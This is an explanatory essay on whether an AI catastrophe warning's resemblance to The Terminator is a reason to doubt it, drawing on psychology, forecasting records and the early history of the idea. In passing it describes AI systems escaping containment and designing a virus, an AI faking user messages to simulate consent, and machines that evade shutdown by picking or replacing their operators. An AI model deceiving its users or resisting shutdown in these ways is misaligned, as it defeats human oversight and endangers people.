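# The "science fiction" objection to AI catastrophe stories

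## What the "science fiction" objection says

The "science fiction" objection is a common reply to warnings that artificial intelligence could kill very large numbers of people or take control away from them. People who raise it point out that the warning resembles the plot of a film, usually *The Terminator*, and treat the resemblance as a reason not to take the warning seriously. People can use the objection to make several different claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

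Critics had plenty of occasion to raise the objection in September 2026. Warnings from inside the industry had revived a long-running debate, according to BNN Bloomberg's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic then estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10%, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

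Butterick (2026), a lawyer and programmer who had started the first lawsuits against generative AI companies over their use of copyrighted work, responded four days after the resignation with *Big AI to humanity*. He complained that media predictions of an AI catastrophe remain "unhelpfully rooted in sci-fi scenarios", an error he calls the "Skynet fallacy". His example was a hypothetical in a *New York Times* op-ed, in which rogue AIs "hack out of their container" and design a virus that spreads out of control.

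Someone can openly make the objection and still accept a good part of the warning. Butterick, for example, doesn't think AI is safe. He calls the escape in the op-ed plausible and already happening, and links to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In 2024 he predicted that a catastrophe from failed alignment was much more likely than one from "sci-fi-style malignant agency". He complains that such scenarios are mainly "a vessel for fear" and point to no realistic change in policy.

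### AI catastrophe stories and *The Terminator*

The op-ed passage is a short AI catastrophe story, meaning a concrete sequence of events in which AI systems cause mass death or take control from people. In this one, some AI systems break out of the computers that confine them and design a virus, which spreads and kills people. Hubinger's figure is not a story because it is a probability with no events attached. Coxon's posts fall somewhere between the two. He warned of systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources", but he did not describe a sequence of events in which they do so.

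Skynet, from James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator*, is a computer network that the US military builds and trusts to run its defences. It becomes intelligent, judges all humans to be a threat and starts a nuclear war. Machines then hunt the survivors. In 2029, when the resistance is close to winning, Skynet sends a robot assassin in human skin back to Los angeles in 1984 to kill Sarah Connor, the future mother of the resistance leader. A soldier, Kyle Reese, follows to protect her. Reese dies, and Connor crushes the robot in a factory press.

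Most of the film is a chase. The part people mean by "Skynet" takes up one speech by Reese and a few scenes of the future war. In a detail added by the 1991 sequel, which many people remember better, the operators panic when the system becomes self-aware and try to switch it off, and it launches its missiles in response. The name now stands for a stock plot, the Skynet trope, in which a machine becomes self-aware and attacks humanity.

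Real warnings only partly overlap with that plot. In R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), the columnist Steven Greenhut reports asking an AI agent how doomsday might happen. It listed lethal pathogens, destroying infrastructure, nuclear attacks, and manipulating people into destroying one another. Greenhut matched only the nuclear attacks to the film.

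### Dismissals that rest on something else

Vice President JD Vance's remarks about "Frankenstein", also from September 2026, invoke a fictional monster without calling the danger of AI imaginary. Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) quotes him from the All-In Podcast, a business and technology show. Vance mimicked AI executives who announce that they have built Frankenstein and then propose world governance as the cure. He replied, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." If it was too late for that, he wanted them to build defences and give those to the companies asking for them. He used the monster as a name for the danger, blamed its builders and rejected their remedy. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, reports that he called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse".

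Other prominent dismissals that autumn also rested on their own grounds. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was asked about an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science". (Hinton himself had told CNN that such numbers amount to a "wild guess".) Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of a "doom loop" of fears. According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), he thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. President Trump alleged bad faith. Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026) reports that he spoke of a "SICK conspiracy".

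Some critics use the vocabulary of fiction but base their argument on something else. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed. Huang likewise spoke of "doomsday narratives" in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), but his complaint there was again that the predictions had no basis in science.

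A few press quotations can't establish how common each ground is, among politicians or anyone else. But the grounds affect what communicators can achieve. Removing every trace of Skynet from a warning doesn't answer Huang, who wants evidence, or Trump, who suspects a plot.

### Three claims in one reply

*Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026), a commentary on the American conservative site The Patriot Post, says in its summary line that science fiction sometimes gets the future right, but that "we are not living in the plot of The Terminator". Someone who says this kind of thing might mean any of three things.

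The psychological claim is that people believe a warning less when it resembles fiction. This is a claim about audiences, so it could be true whether or not AI is dangerous. It worries campaigners most because it implies that the vivid scenarios they wrote to make the danger clear are making people less likely to believe the warning.

The social claim is that taking the warning seriously is embarrassing. Embarrassment can silence people without changing their beliefs. An official could privately put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten but keep quiet because colleagues would laugh. The science-fiction stigma is the loss of credibility or status that a claim, or the person making it, suffers because the claim resembles science fiction.

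Recent politics has produced at least one apparent counter-example. In *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, Lynch (2026) reported in December that Kanishka Narayan, the British government's AI minister, had suggested he was worried that the technology could lead to human extinction. But Narayan spoke a few days after the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told MPs of a warning that AI could advance beyond human control. A junior colleague risks little ridicule by repeating what the head of government has just said in Parliament. The case shows that a minister can now say this in public, but not whether it would have embarrassed the first person to say it.

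The evidential claim is that a warning's resemblance to fiction is a reason to doubt it. This claim is about whether the warning is true, so people's reactions to the warning are irrelevant. Supporting the claim would require showing either that predictions resembling fiction come true less often than comparable predictions that don't, or that the people making this prediction took it from films rather than from evidence.

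The evidential claim is harder to state than it looks, for two reasons. First, resembling a film doesn't make a documented event less real, so the resemblance can only bear on claims whose truth is still open. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 1,664 incidents of lost control in 2026, including one in which an AI system inserted fake messages from its user to simulate consent. Greenhut writes in his op-ed that the group's report reads like a scene from the film just before Skynet becomes self-aware, but the incidents in it had already happened. Second, Finn (2026) argues in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* that AI has always been "a science fictional idea", partly because its builders are trying to make something that nobody really understands in humans. If he is right, most forecasts about advanced AI, including the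 correct ones, will resemble a story, and the resemblance alone will be little help in telling which are correct.

Confusing these claims leads to bad arguments on both sides. The fact that people laugh at a warning doesn't make it false. And if an advocate shows that listeners are reacting to surface features, that explains their doubt but doesn't give them a reason to drop it.

### The opposite hypothesis

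Films might also make an AI catastrophe more believable. People tend to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. If that applies here, *The Terminator* has helped the campaigners, because people who have watched machines hunt humans through ruins can easily picture an AI catastrophe.

Greenhut's op-ed contains both hypotheses. Its headline tells readers to calm down because Terminators aren't coming yet, and Greenhut concedes in the first sentence that people "steeped in dystopian movies" can easily start thinking about a bunker. Franzen is a case on the other side because he grew up on science fiction and is unworried. His reasons have nothing to do with films. He thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people would have comparably powerful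 AIs on their own side.

Opinion polls don't settle whether films like The Terminator make people more or less likely to believe that AI is dangerous. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research poll, with roughly 2,300 responses, in which 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. (The firm is aligned with the Democrats, and a technology think tank has accused it of asking leading questions in its AI polling.) But there is no comparison group of Americans who have never heard of the Terminator, so nobody can tell whether the films raised or lowered that figure.

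Both hypotheses could be true. The same film could make the danger easy to picture and also make it seem fictional, and which effect is stronger could vary from person to person. Or the film could make people privately more likely to believe in the danger but less willing to admit it.

### What a test would need

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick answer from an easy cue instead of a full weighing of the evidence. A bias is a systematic error, which leans in the same direction and so doesn't cancel out over many judgements. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrated the difference with eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, a heuristic that usually works well. In haze it leads to a bias, because people consistently overestimate distances.

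"That sounds like a film" is a similar cue. It is close to the absurdity heuristic, in which people judge a claim improbable because it is very unlike what they are used to. This shortcut rightly leads people to disbelieve a stranger who says he has come from 2029. A critic who calls it a bias in the case of AI has to show that it misleads people there, not just that it is a shortcut.

An experiment could test whether telling the risk as a story lowers belief. Researchers would write up the same risk as a story and as an argument, keeping the AI's abilities, the outcome, the named author and the approximate length the same. They would randomly assign each reader to one version, then measure belief and perceived realism, which is roughly how far readers judge that the events could happen and fit the facts. The psychological claim predicts lower scores for the story, while the opposite hypothesis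 predicts higher belief.

Both groups have to answer the same general question about what they believe. Suppose a reader gives the op-ed's AIs a 50% chance of breaking out, a 20% chance of then designing the virus, and a 20% chance that the virus, once designed, spreads uncontrollably. The whole story then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. The same reader might, without contradiction, give 10% to an AI catastrophe by any route, because the story is only one route among many. If researchers asked one group about "this scenario" and the other about "a catastrophe caused by AI", the story would appear to lose credibility even if both groups held the same beliefs.

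A study would also need to separate story form from resemblance to a film. A story can be quite unlike *The Terminator* if companies and ministries hand one decision after another to AI systems until nobody can take them back, and no machine ever becomes self-aware. An argument can also mention Skynet in its first line. The cleanest design would therefore have four groups, which would read either stories or arguments, with or without the film resemblance. It would use several texts of each kind, since one clumsy story reveals little about stories in general. A fifth group that reads nothing would be worth the expense, because campaigners would want to know whether a story that persuades less well than an argument still persuades better than reading nothing.

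Testing the social claim requires different measurements, such as whether readers who believe the warning would repeat it to colleagues or sign a petition under their own names, and what they think of a person who does. No experiment on readers can test the evidential claim, because readers' reactions are not evidence of what AI systems will do.

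## The absurdity heuristic and when it misleads

People often respond to forecasts about future technology with "That's absurd!" Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, tried to explain this reaction in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). He starts from the representativeness heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman described in the 1970s. People who use it judge how likely a thing is to belong to a group, or to result from a process, by how closely it resembles a typical case. For example, they guess that a shy, tidy man is a librarian rather than a salesman, although there are far more salesmen.

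The absurdity heuristic would be the reverse, in that a lack of resemblance makes an event seem less likely. Eggs don't unscramble themselves and dead people don't come back to life, so few people would believe a report that either had happened. Yudkowsky also listed "machines thinking", an example few people would choose today.

Yudkowsky also suspected that people react more strongly when the absurdity exposes a bad plan or a swindle. Someone who claims to have seen a little blue man in the street seems odd, but people react more sharply if he asks for their wallets and promises that the little blue man will bring them a pot of gold in return. Warnings about AI usually come with a request for money, laws or a slowdown, so if Yudkowsky is right, they should provoke the sharper reaction too.

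### When the heuristic becomes a bias

Most things fall when you let go of them, so a person who expects every object to fall will nearly always be right. A helium balloon is an exception, and Yudkowsky asks when people could predict such exceptions. He names three circumstances in which the absurdity heuristic produces absurdity bias.

People who know the law of buoyancy can calculate that a helium balloon will rise. A litre of air weighs about 1.2 grams and a litre of helium less than 0.2, so each litre of helium can lift about a gram. They should trust this sum over the feeling that objects don't fall upward, but Yudkowsky thinks people find it hard to take a mere calculation seriously until they see the balloon rise. His historical example is the American radio inventor Lee de Forest, who faced fraud charges in 1913 for selling stock in his Radio Telephone Company. His accusers quoted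 his promise that people would soon be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic, and called such statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". Two years later, engineers sent speech from Virginia to Paris.

Good abstract information can also come from studies, without a law behind it. Yudkowsky's example is the finding that spending on medicine beyond what people already get has no net effect on health. Someone who rejects this only because medicine obviously cures people would be showing the bias. But the finding is disputed, and a reader might reject it after examining the studies closely, so disbelief alone doesn't show bias.

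The remaining circumstance is the one that matters most for forecasts. Sometimes the surface features of the world change so much over the period in question that the heuristic has nothing stable to work with. Yudkowsky thinks this is true of the future over fifty-year intervals. He doesn't conclude that anything can happen. Many events of the 20th century would have seemed absurd in the 19th, he writes, but none of them violated the conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. (A commenter pointed out that nuclear reactions do violate the 1850 version of that law, and that physicists rescued it by counting mass as a form of energy.)

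AI catastrophe fits some of these circumstances better than others. Nobody has a calculation about advanced AI comparable to the one for the balloon. There is plenty of abstract information, including researchers' estimates, but the researchers disagree, so a listener who gives their warnings little weight may be judging the evidence rather than ignoring it. The argument from an unstable future looks more promising for those who give the warnings, but Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk covers a single decade, and most of the world's surface features stay the same over ten years. Advocates have to argue that AI is changing fast enough to be an exception.

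### What experiments show about improbable events

Yudkowsky gave no experimental evidence that people have an absurdity heuristic. The nearest research is about how people decide whether an event is possible, and most of it is on children. In 2007 the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children and adults whether various things could happen in real life. Some were ordinary, such as eating an apple, some were improbable, such as drinking onion juice, and some were impossible, such as walking through a brick wall. Adults said the improbable events could happen, but children aged 4 to 6 mostly said they could not, and even 8-year-olds accepted them much less often than adults.

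Many research groups have since replicated the result, including with children in China and Iran, as Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026) report in their review *Denying the possible*. The children understand that rare things happen. If they see a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one, they agree that a person could draw the red one without looking. But they reject events that are strange as well as rare.

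Even toddlers may tell the impossible from the improbable in some settings. Stahl and Feigenson (2024), in *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable*, compared how well 335 children aged 2 and 3 learned after watching nearly identical events. When a machine that seemed to contain no "blicks" produced one anyway, the children usually remembered the made-up name, according to WBHM's *Impossible, you say?*. Shtulman, whose own results conflict with these, suggests that children do worse when they have no physical evidence in front of them. A scenario about future AI is a verbal description, with no such evidence to look at.

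Adults behave differently, which limits how much these findings explain about the science fiction objection. If adults had a quick reflex to call strange things impossible and had merely learned to overrule it, hurrying them should bring it back. Experimenters gave adults 1.5 seconds to decide what a man could do if his car broke down on the way to the airport. Inside Science reports that hurried people often said immoral actions, such as sneaking onto public transport, were impossible, while people with more time accepted them as possible. But Goulding and colleagues note that time pressure doesn't make adults more likely to call improbable events impossible.

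Adults do seem to judge whether an event is possible by whether they think something similar has already happened. Most people agree that a person could live to 120 but not to 200, though few could name the biology that rules out 200. They have heard of people who lived past 100 but of nobody who came near 200. Relying on precedent in this way is close to what Yudkowsky described, and it would make any unprecedented catastrophe hard to believe in, whether or not a film had shown it.

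Precedents can also change children's minds about what is possible. In *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events*, Goulding and Friedman told 120 children aged 4 to 6 either ordinary or improbable facts, then asked them about a related improbable event. Children in this line of research more readily accept that someone could keep a zebra as a pet if they have first heard of someone with a pet elephant. Learning how a thing works helps less by itself. Explaining juicers with apples as the example didn't persuade children that anyone could drink cauliflower juice, but the same explanation with pickles made them more willing to accept it.

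Researchers asked 6- and 7-year-olds to explain how improbable and impossible events could happen. The children came up with explanations, such as that a peacock came from a pet shop, but still overwhelmingly denied that the events could happen. Goulding and colleagues suggest that the children may have been working out how the events would happen in a story. People who write detailed AI catastrophe scenarios should worry that readers might likewise follow every step without taking any of it as a claim about the real world.

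The experiments are only an analogy, because participants judged whether something could ever happen, while an adult who dismisses AI catastrophe usually means that it is very unlikely. Someone can accept that an event is possible and still give it a one-in-a-million chance.

### Sandberg's silliness heuristic

Unfamiliarity only partly explains the objection. A machine uprising has no precedent, but it is an extremely familiar plot, and people who mention *The Terminator* are complaining about that familiarity. Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg offered a wider theory in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic* (2012).

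Researchers at Cambridge had just announced a project to study threats to human survival, including AI. Newspapers illustrated the story with red-eyed robot heads. One headline announced that a "Terminator centre" would open at the university, and another said "boffins" feared the rise of the machines. Sandberg complained that such coverage moves the subject into a category that people dismiss without thinking. He called the mechanism the silliness heuristic, in which people glance at the surface of a message to decide whether it deserves any attention.

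He divided silliness into four kinds. A claim is epistemically silly if it looks like nonsense, offends common sense, seems wildly improbable, or lacks credible experts and evidence. It is practically silly if its truth or falsity would make no difference to the listener. Butterick's complaint that AI catastrophe scenarios point to no realistic change in policy is of this kind. Social silliness is the risk of looking foolish or becoming associated with the wrong people. An idea is politically silly if it has few supporters, if discussing it might harm the community, or if it offends something people hold sacred.

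When a reader asked whether this was just the absurdity heuristic under another name, Sandberg replied that the heuristic covers mainly epistemic bias, which affects what people believe. So someone who believes in the danger but keeps quiet out of embarrassment isn't showing absurdity bias.

Sandberg compared silliness to disgust because both spread by contact. People treat a message linked to something silly as silly too, whatever its merits. The press then strengthens the link. Journalists want a striking contrast, such as old Cambridge worrying about robots, and an image that readers recognise. They therefore use the Terminator, even if the researchers have explained that they have a quite different danger in mind. Other newspapers copy the story and distort it a little more. Readers form their idea of the research from these stories, and so do the journalists who write the next ones.

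This is a plausible account of how the association arises, but Sandberg had no measurements of what readers thought before or after they saw a robot head. His categories also cover nearly every reason for ignoring a message, including good ones such as a lack of evidence. He answers that people who react to a message's surface features seldom check the evidence, and bring up its absence mainly to end the discussion.

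He didn't argue that every silly-sounding risk deserves research. If experts disagreed about whether an asteroid would hit the Earth, most people would happily pay astronomers to find out. Hardly anyone would pay for a study of the risk from summoning demons. Many people put AI in the same group as the demons, and Sandberg's objection was that they do so before checking whether experts disagree. He thought the effort spent on checking should grow with the initial probability of the claim, its importance if true and the work that an answer would save. (He also had advice for researchers on presenting such risks without setting off the reaction.)

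### Has crying "absurd" done worse than guessing?

Yudkowsky's boldest claim is that over the last few centuries, the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy". Entropy here measures uncertainty, and for a yes-or-no question it is highest when each answer gets 50%. He means that people who called predictions absurd would have done better to give each one a 50% chance.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post doubted that the heuristic performs so badly. It obviously has a terrible record among things that looked absurd a century ago and then happened, but those cases were selected because they happened. People remember de Forest because he was right, and nobody keeps a list of the inventors whose absurd-sounding promises failed. The commenter recalled a set of predictions from 1900, about half of which had come true or nearly so, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because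 it doesn't show which of them readers at the time had found absurd.

Another commenter replied that the selection hardly matters, because the penalty for confident disbelief is so large when it turns out wrong. If "absurd" means a probability of 1%, and one such claim in ten comes true, a person who calls all ten absurd loses far more on the true one than he gains on the other nine.

The logarithmic score allows an exact check. A forecaster's score is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. Suppose three people judge the same ten strange claims. One gives every claim a probability of 1%, another 10% and the third 50%.

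| Probability given to each claim | No claim comes true | One comes true | Two come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% ("absurd") | -0.10 | -4.70 | -9.29 |
| 10% | -1.05 | -3.25 | -5.45 |
| 50% ("I don't know") | -6.93 | -6.93 | -6.93 |

If one claim in ten comes true, the person who said 1% for each scores 9 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01, or about -4.70. The commenter is right that this is clearly worse than the -3.25 for correctly saying 10%. But it is clearly better than the -6.93 for saying 50% every time, which is the comparison Yudkowsky made. Calling every claim "absurd" scores worse than saying 50% only if at least two of the ten come true.

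Giving every claim a probability p does worse than giving every claim 50% if the share that comes true exceeds ln(2(1 − p)) / ln((1 − p)/p). This threshold is about 15% when p is 1%, and about 5% when p is one in a million. So whether Yudkowsky is right depends on how often absurd-sounding claims come true and how confident people are when they call something absurd.

Nobody seems to have collected a fair sample of claims that people called absurd, but there are records of experts dismissing possible events in advance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gathered 82,361 predictions from 284 experts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events that the experts said had little or no chance of happening did happen. At that rate, under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gave every such event a 1% chance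 would score about the same as one who gave every event a 50% chance.

Tetlock's questions had three possible answers, however, so ignorance would mean giving each answer 33%, not 50%. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts barely did better than that. A person who says 1% does worse than one who says 33% once about 10% of the dismissed events happen, so an expert who meant 1% by "little or no chance" did worse on those events than someone who knew nothing. An expert who meant 5% roughly broke even. But the questions were about elections and economic growth, and contained nothing that most people would call absurd. Tetlock and his co-authors also complain in *Long range subjective probability* that reviewers keen to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

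In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity and about shorter-term developments. Some were specialists in the threats, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier contests. The organisers recorded every forecast in advance, so the results don't depend on which surprises people remember. One question was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened.

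Over all 38 questions with known answers, though, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. The forecasters were also too optimistic about green technology, expecting machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much in 2024 as they actually did. So expecting nothing strange generally worked well in this tournament, but it worked badly on AI. The evidence on AI is limited to four measures of progress in one fast-moving field, and surprises in AI's abilities are different from surprises about its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risks.

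A more dramatic recent case supports the argument less than it seems to. Reynolds, in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, reports that in 2025 a panel of experts gave a median probability of about 20% that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. But experts who give an event a 20% chance aren't calling it absurd, and such events happen one time in five. The example is also selected after the fact, as Yudkowsky's example of de Forest was.

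One of the commenters later decided that people had been using "absurd" to mean either that a claim lacks surface plausibility or that it is almost certainly false. He thought that surface implausibility was some evidence against a claim, but that it could never by itself justify near-certainty about the distant future. The scores support his view. Lowering an estimate from 10% to 5% because a scenario sounds outlandish risks only a small loss in score, but someone who lowers it to one in a million must be right about such things more than 95% of the time to score as well as a person who always says "I don't know".

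### Whether anyone can do without it

The blogger Scott Alexander defends absurdity judgments, although he takes AI risk seriously. A reader had objected to his mocking Neom, a Saudi development whose plans included a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. Alexander's main argument against it had been that this was absurd. In Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, he looks for a better argument. He could calculate that the project would cost ten times its budget, but that assumes the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could study Saudi construction costs, but that assumes they aren't hiding some amazing technology. Each argument depends on dismissing some possibility only because it seems absurd, and the alternative is to keep investigating such possibilities forever.

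His solution when writing for other people is to stop at the first level the audience accepts. Nobody he knew thought Neom would work, so he could stop at once. He objects when writers claim to settle a disputed question but only laugh at one side. As a young man he looked for rebuttals of a book on extrasensory perception and found only sceptics calling its believers morons. By this standard, a critic may laugh at the idea of AI catastrophe among friends who already agree, but not in a debate with people who don't.

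The harder problem is knowing when to stop while thinking alone. Alexander accepts Yudkowsky's conditions but says they help mainly when someone else has already supplied the facts that contradict one's intuition. He offers remedies that he admits are modest. People can track how their predictions turn out, and if things they give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, they are dismissing too much. They can also occasionally investigate something they feel sure of, or reconsider when someone they trust asks them to.

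People can also ask why a claim came to their attention. A random number between one and a million could be 282,058, but nobody has a reason to suspect it. Neom deserves some thought because a government is spending $500 billion on it, and a doubter has to explain why a government would spend that much on an absurd idea. Alexander's explanation is that the ruler is a megalomaniac whom people are afraid to contradict. He admits that he hates this sort of argument, because it explains why people believe something without showing that they are wrong. Critics of AI warnings argue the same way when they attribute the warnings to hype or a conspiracy.

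*Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* is an attempt to state what a person who laughs at AI risk might reasonably have in mind. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future.) In it, a sceptic called Bob listens to Alice, who believes in the danger. Bob's most ambitious argument is that the total value of what people consume has grown for about 12,000 years, through every war and plague, and that extinction would break the trend. Commenters replied that the curve measures production and doesn't require the producers to be human. An equation fitted to the curve gives no meaningful values after 2047. Also, no civilisation's records can include its own extinction, so every surviving civilisation will find a record without one.

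Bob also knows that clever theories often fail. A reply in the discussion compares Alice's arguments to Marxist predictions that capitalism would collapse, which convinced many intelligent people. In another reply's example, Yudkowsky's model of AI might imply a 99% risk, but if the model has only a 20% chance of being right, and there is a further 40% chance that it is wrong and catastrophe comes some other way, the risk is about 60%. Distrust of theories can therefore greatly lower a very high estimate, but it can't produce a tiny one unless Bob already has a reason to think that AI is safe when the theory fails.

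Bob should also be cautious because Alice gains status or donations if he believes her, and she may just be good at arguing. Her picture of the world may be too gloomy as well, because most discussion of AI risk takes place online, where bad news spreads easily.

The argument about science fiction itself depends on which ideas Bob hears about. Suppose there are 100 good ideas and 100 bad ones, and half of each group appears in science fiction. Bob hears of all the good ideas, because people find them useful, but he hears of a bad idea only if science fiction has made it famous. So he knows 100 ideas from science fiction, of which 50 are good, and 50 ideas from elsewhere, all of them good. For Bob, a link to science fiction is a bad sign, even though science fiction writers in this example are no worse than anyone else at picking good ideas.

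The result no longer holds if bad ideas also reach him in other ways, such as through advertising or politics. It also matters less once he has examined the idea. Several commenters said the same of the whole set of arguments, which they thought reasonable for deciding whether a subject deserves an hour of attention but a poor substitute for the details afterwards. The post claims no more than that. It rates the case for AI risk as at least as strong as the case from ridicule, and proposes checking how often such gut reactions were right in the past.

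## Is resemblance to a film plot evidence against a risk?

The machine learning researcher David Krueger once listed the quick reasons that people in his field have for not giving AI takeover any of their time. One is that the worry comes "straight out of science fiction". AI researchers didn't come up with it, Hollywood did, and science fiction writers pick premises that entertain, whether or not the technology could ever work that way. Krueger doesn't endorse the argument. He wrote the list from the point of view of someone who had barely met the subject, and he thinks many of the reactions on it rest on misunderstandings. (One safety researcher complained in the comments that some items were deliberate strawmen.)

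The argument is that the idea came from films, not from people who study AI, and that film-makers choose ideas for their entertainment value, so an idea's appearance in a film is no sign that it is true. The conclusion is that the idea deserves little credence, but this follows only if nobody has since found a better reason to believe it. Krueger's version leaves that premise unstated. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the ring structure of benzene from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists believe in the ring because of experiments, and its origin in a daydream isn't evidence against it.

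### Who had the idea first

In 1951, more than thirty years before *The Terminator*, Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*. He asked his listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible. Such machines would not die, he said, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger, includes the passage.

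Turing is a complicated example of the worry arising outside fiction, though, because he ended that sentence by referring to *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel by Samuel Butler. Scholars also disagree about how serious he was. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the vision "hackneyed" and "comic-strip stuff", which is roughly the science fiction objection applied to Turing. But Butler had first predicted the supremacy of machines outside fiction, in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper that he wrote after reading Darwin.

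The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a much fuller argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He began with existing machines that played checkers. They used a record of past games to adjust how much weight they gave to things like the number of pieces on the board. After 10 to 20 hours, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener argued that people could in principle study and correct such a machine, but might do so too late because it works so much faster than they do.

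Wiener then imagined a learning machine in charge of the button in a nuclear war. Its builders couldn't train it on real wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the expense of the nation's survival. He also gave a more ordinary example, a factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. His general advice was to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

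He did use two stories. In one, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. In the other, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. But the argument doesn't need either story, because it depends on how fast machines learn and act and on how badly people specify what they want.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described a different route to the same danger. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he reasoned that people could set a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. It might lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. By 1970 he was explaining why turning off the power might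 not work. As Muehlhauser quotes him, the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good had already written his 1959 warning when he advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a film with a murderous computer.

The pioneers could still be wrong. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century, and no one did. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted that forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The early texts only show that people who worked on computers published reasons for worrying about them decades before Skynet.

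A critic could argue that the concern came from fiction in general rather than from Hollywood, and the record on that is more mixed. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill every human but one. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines under orders to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Williamson was describing a badly specified purpose 13 years before Wiener's article. A program in Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) fakes its own death so that it can gather power in secret, long before researchers had a name for that kind of deception. In 1966, a novel and a work of non-fiction both described rival powers racing to build a superintelligent computer and losing control to it. Apart from Turing's reference to Butler, a timeline can't show who borrowed from whom. It is still false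 that "AI researchers didn't come up with this concern", though novelists had a part in it too.

### How much the resemblance should change an estimate

If the critic is right that screenwriters don't care about accuracy, a risk's resemblance to a film plot is very weak evidence about whether the risk is real. We can see how weak by using Bayes' rule, which compares how likely an observation would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The observation here is that films depict machines turning on people.

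Say a listener starts out giving the danger a 5% chance of being real. If it is real, there is a 90% chance that films would depict it, since researchers would talk about it and screenwriters would hear them. If it isn't real, there is still an 80% chance, because a machine uprising makes a good film anyway. The updated probability is

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.045 / 0.805, or about 5.6%.

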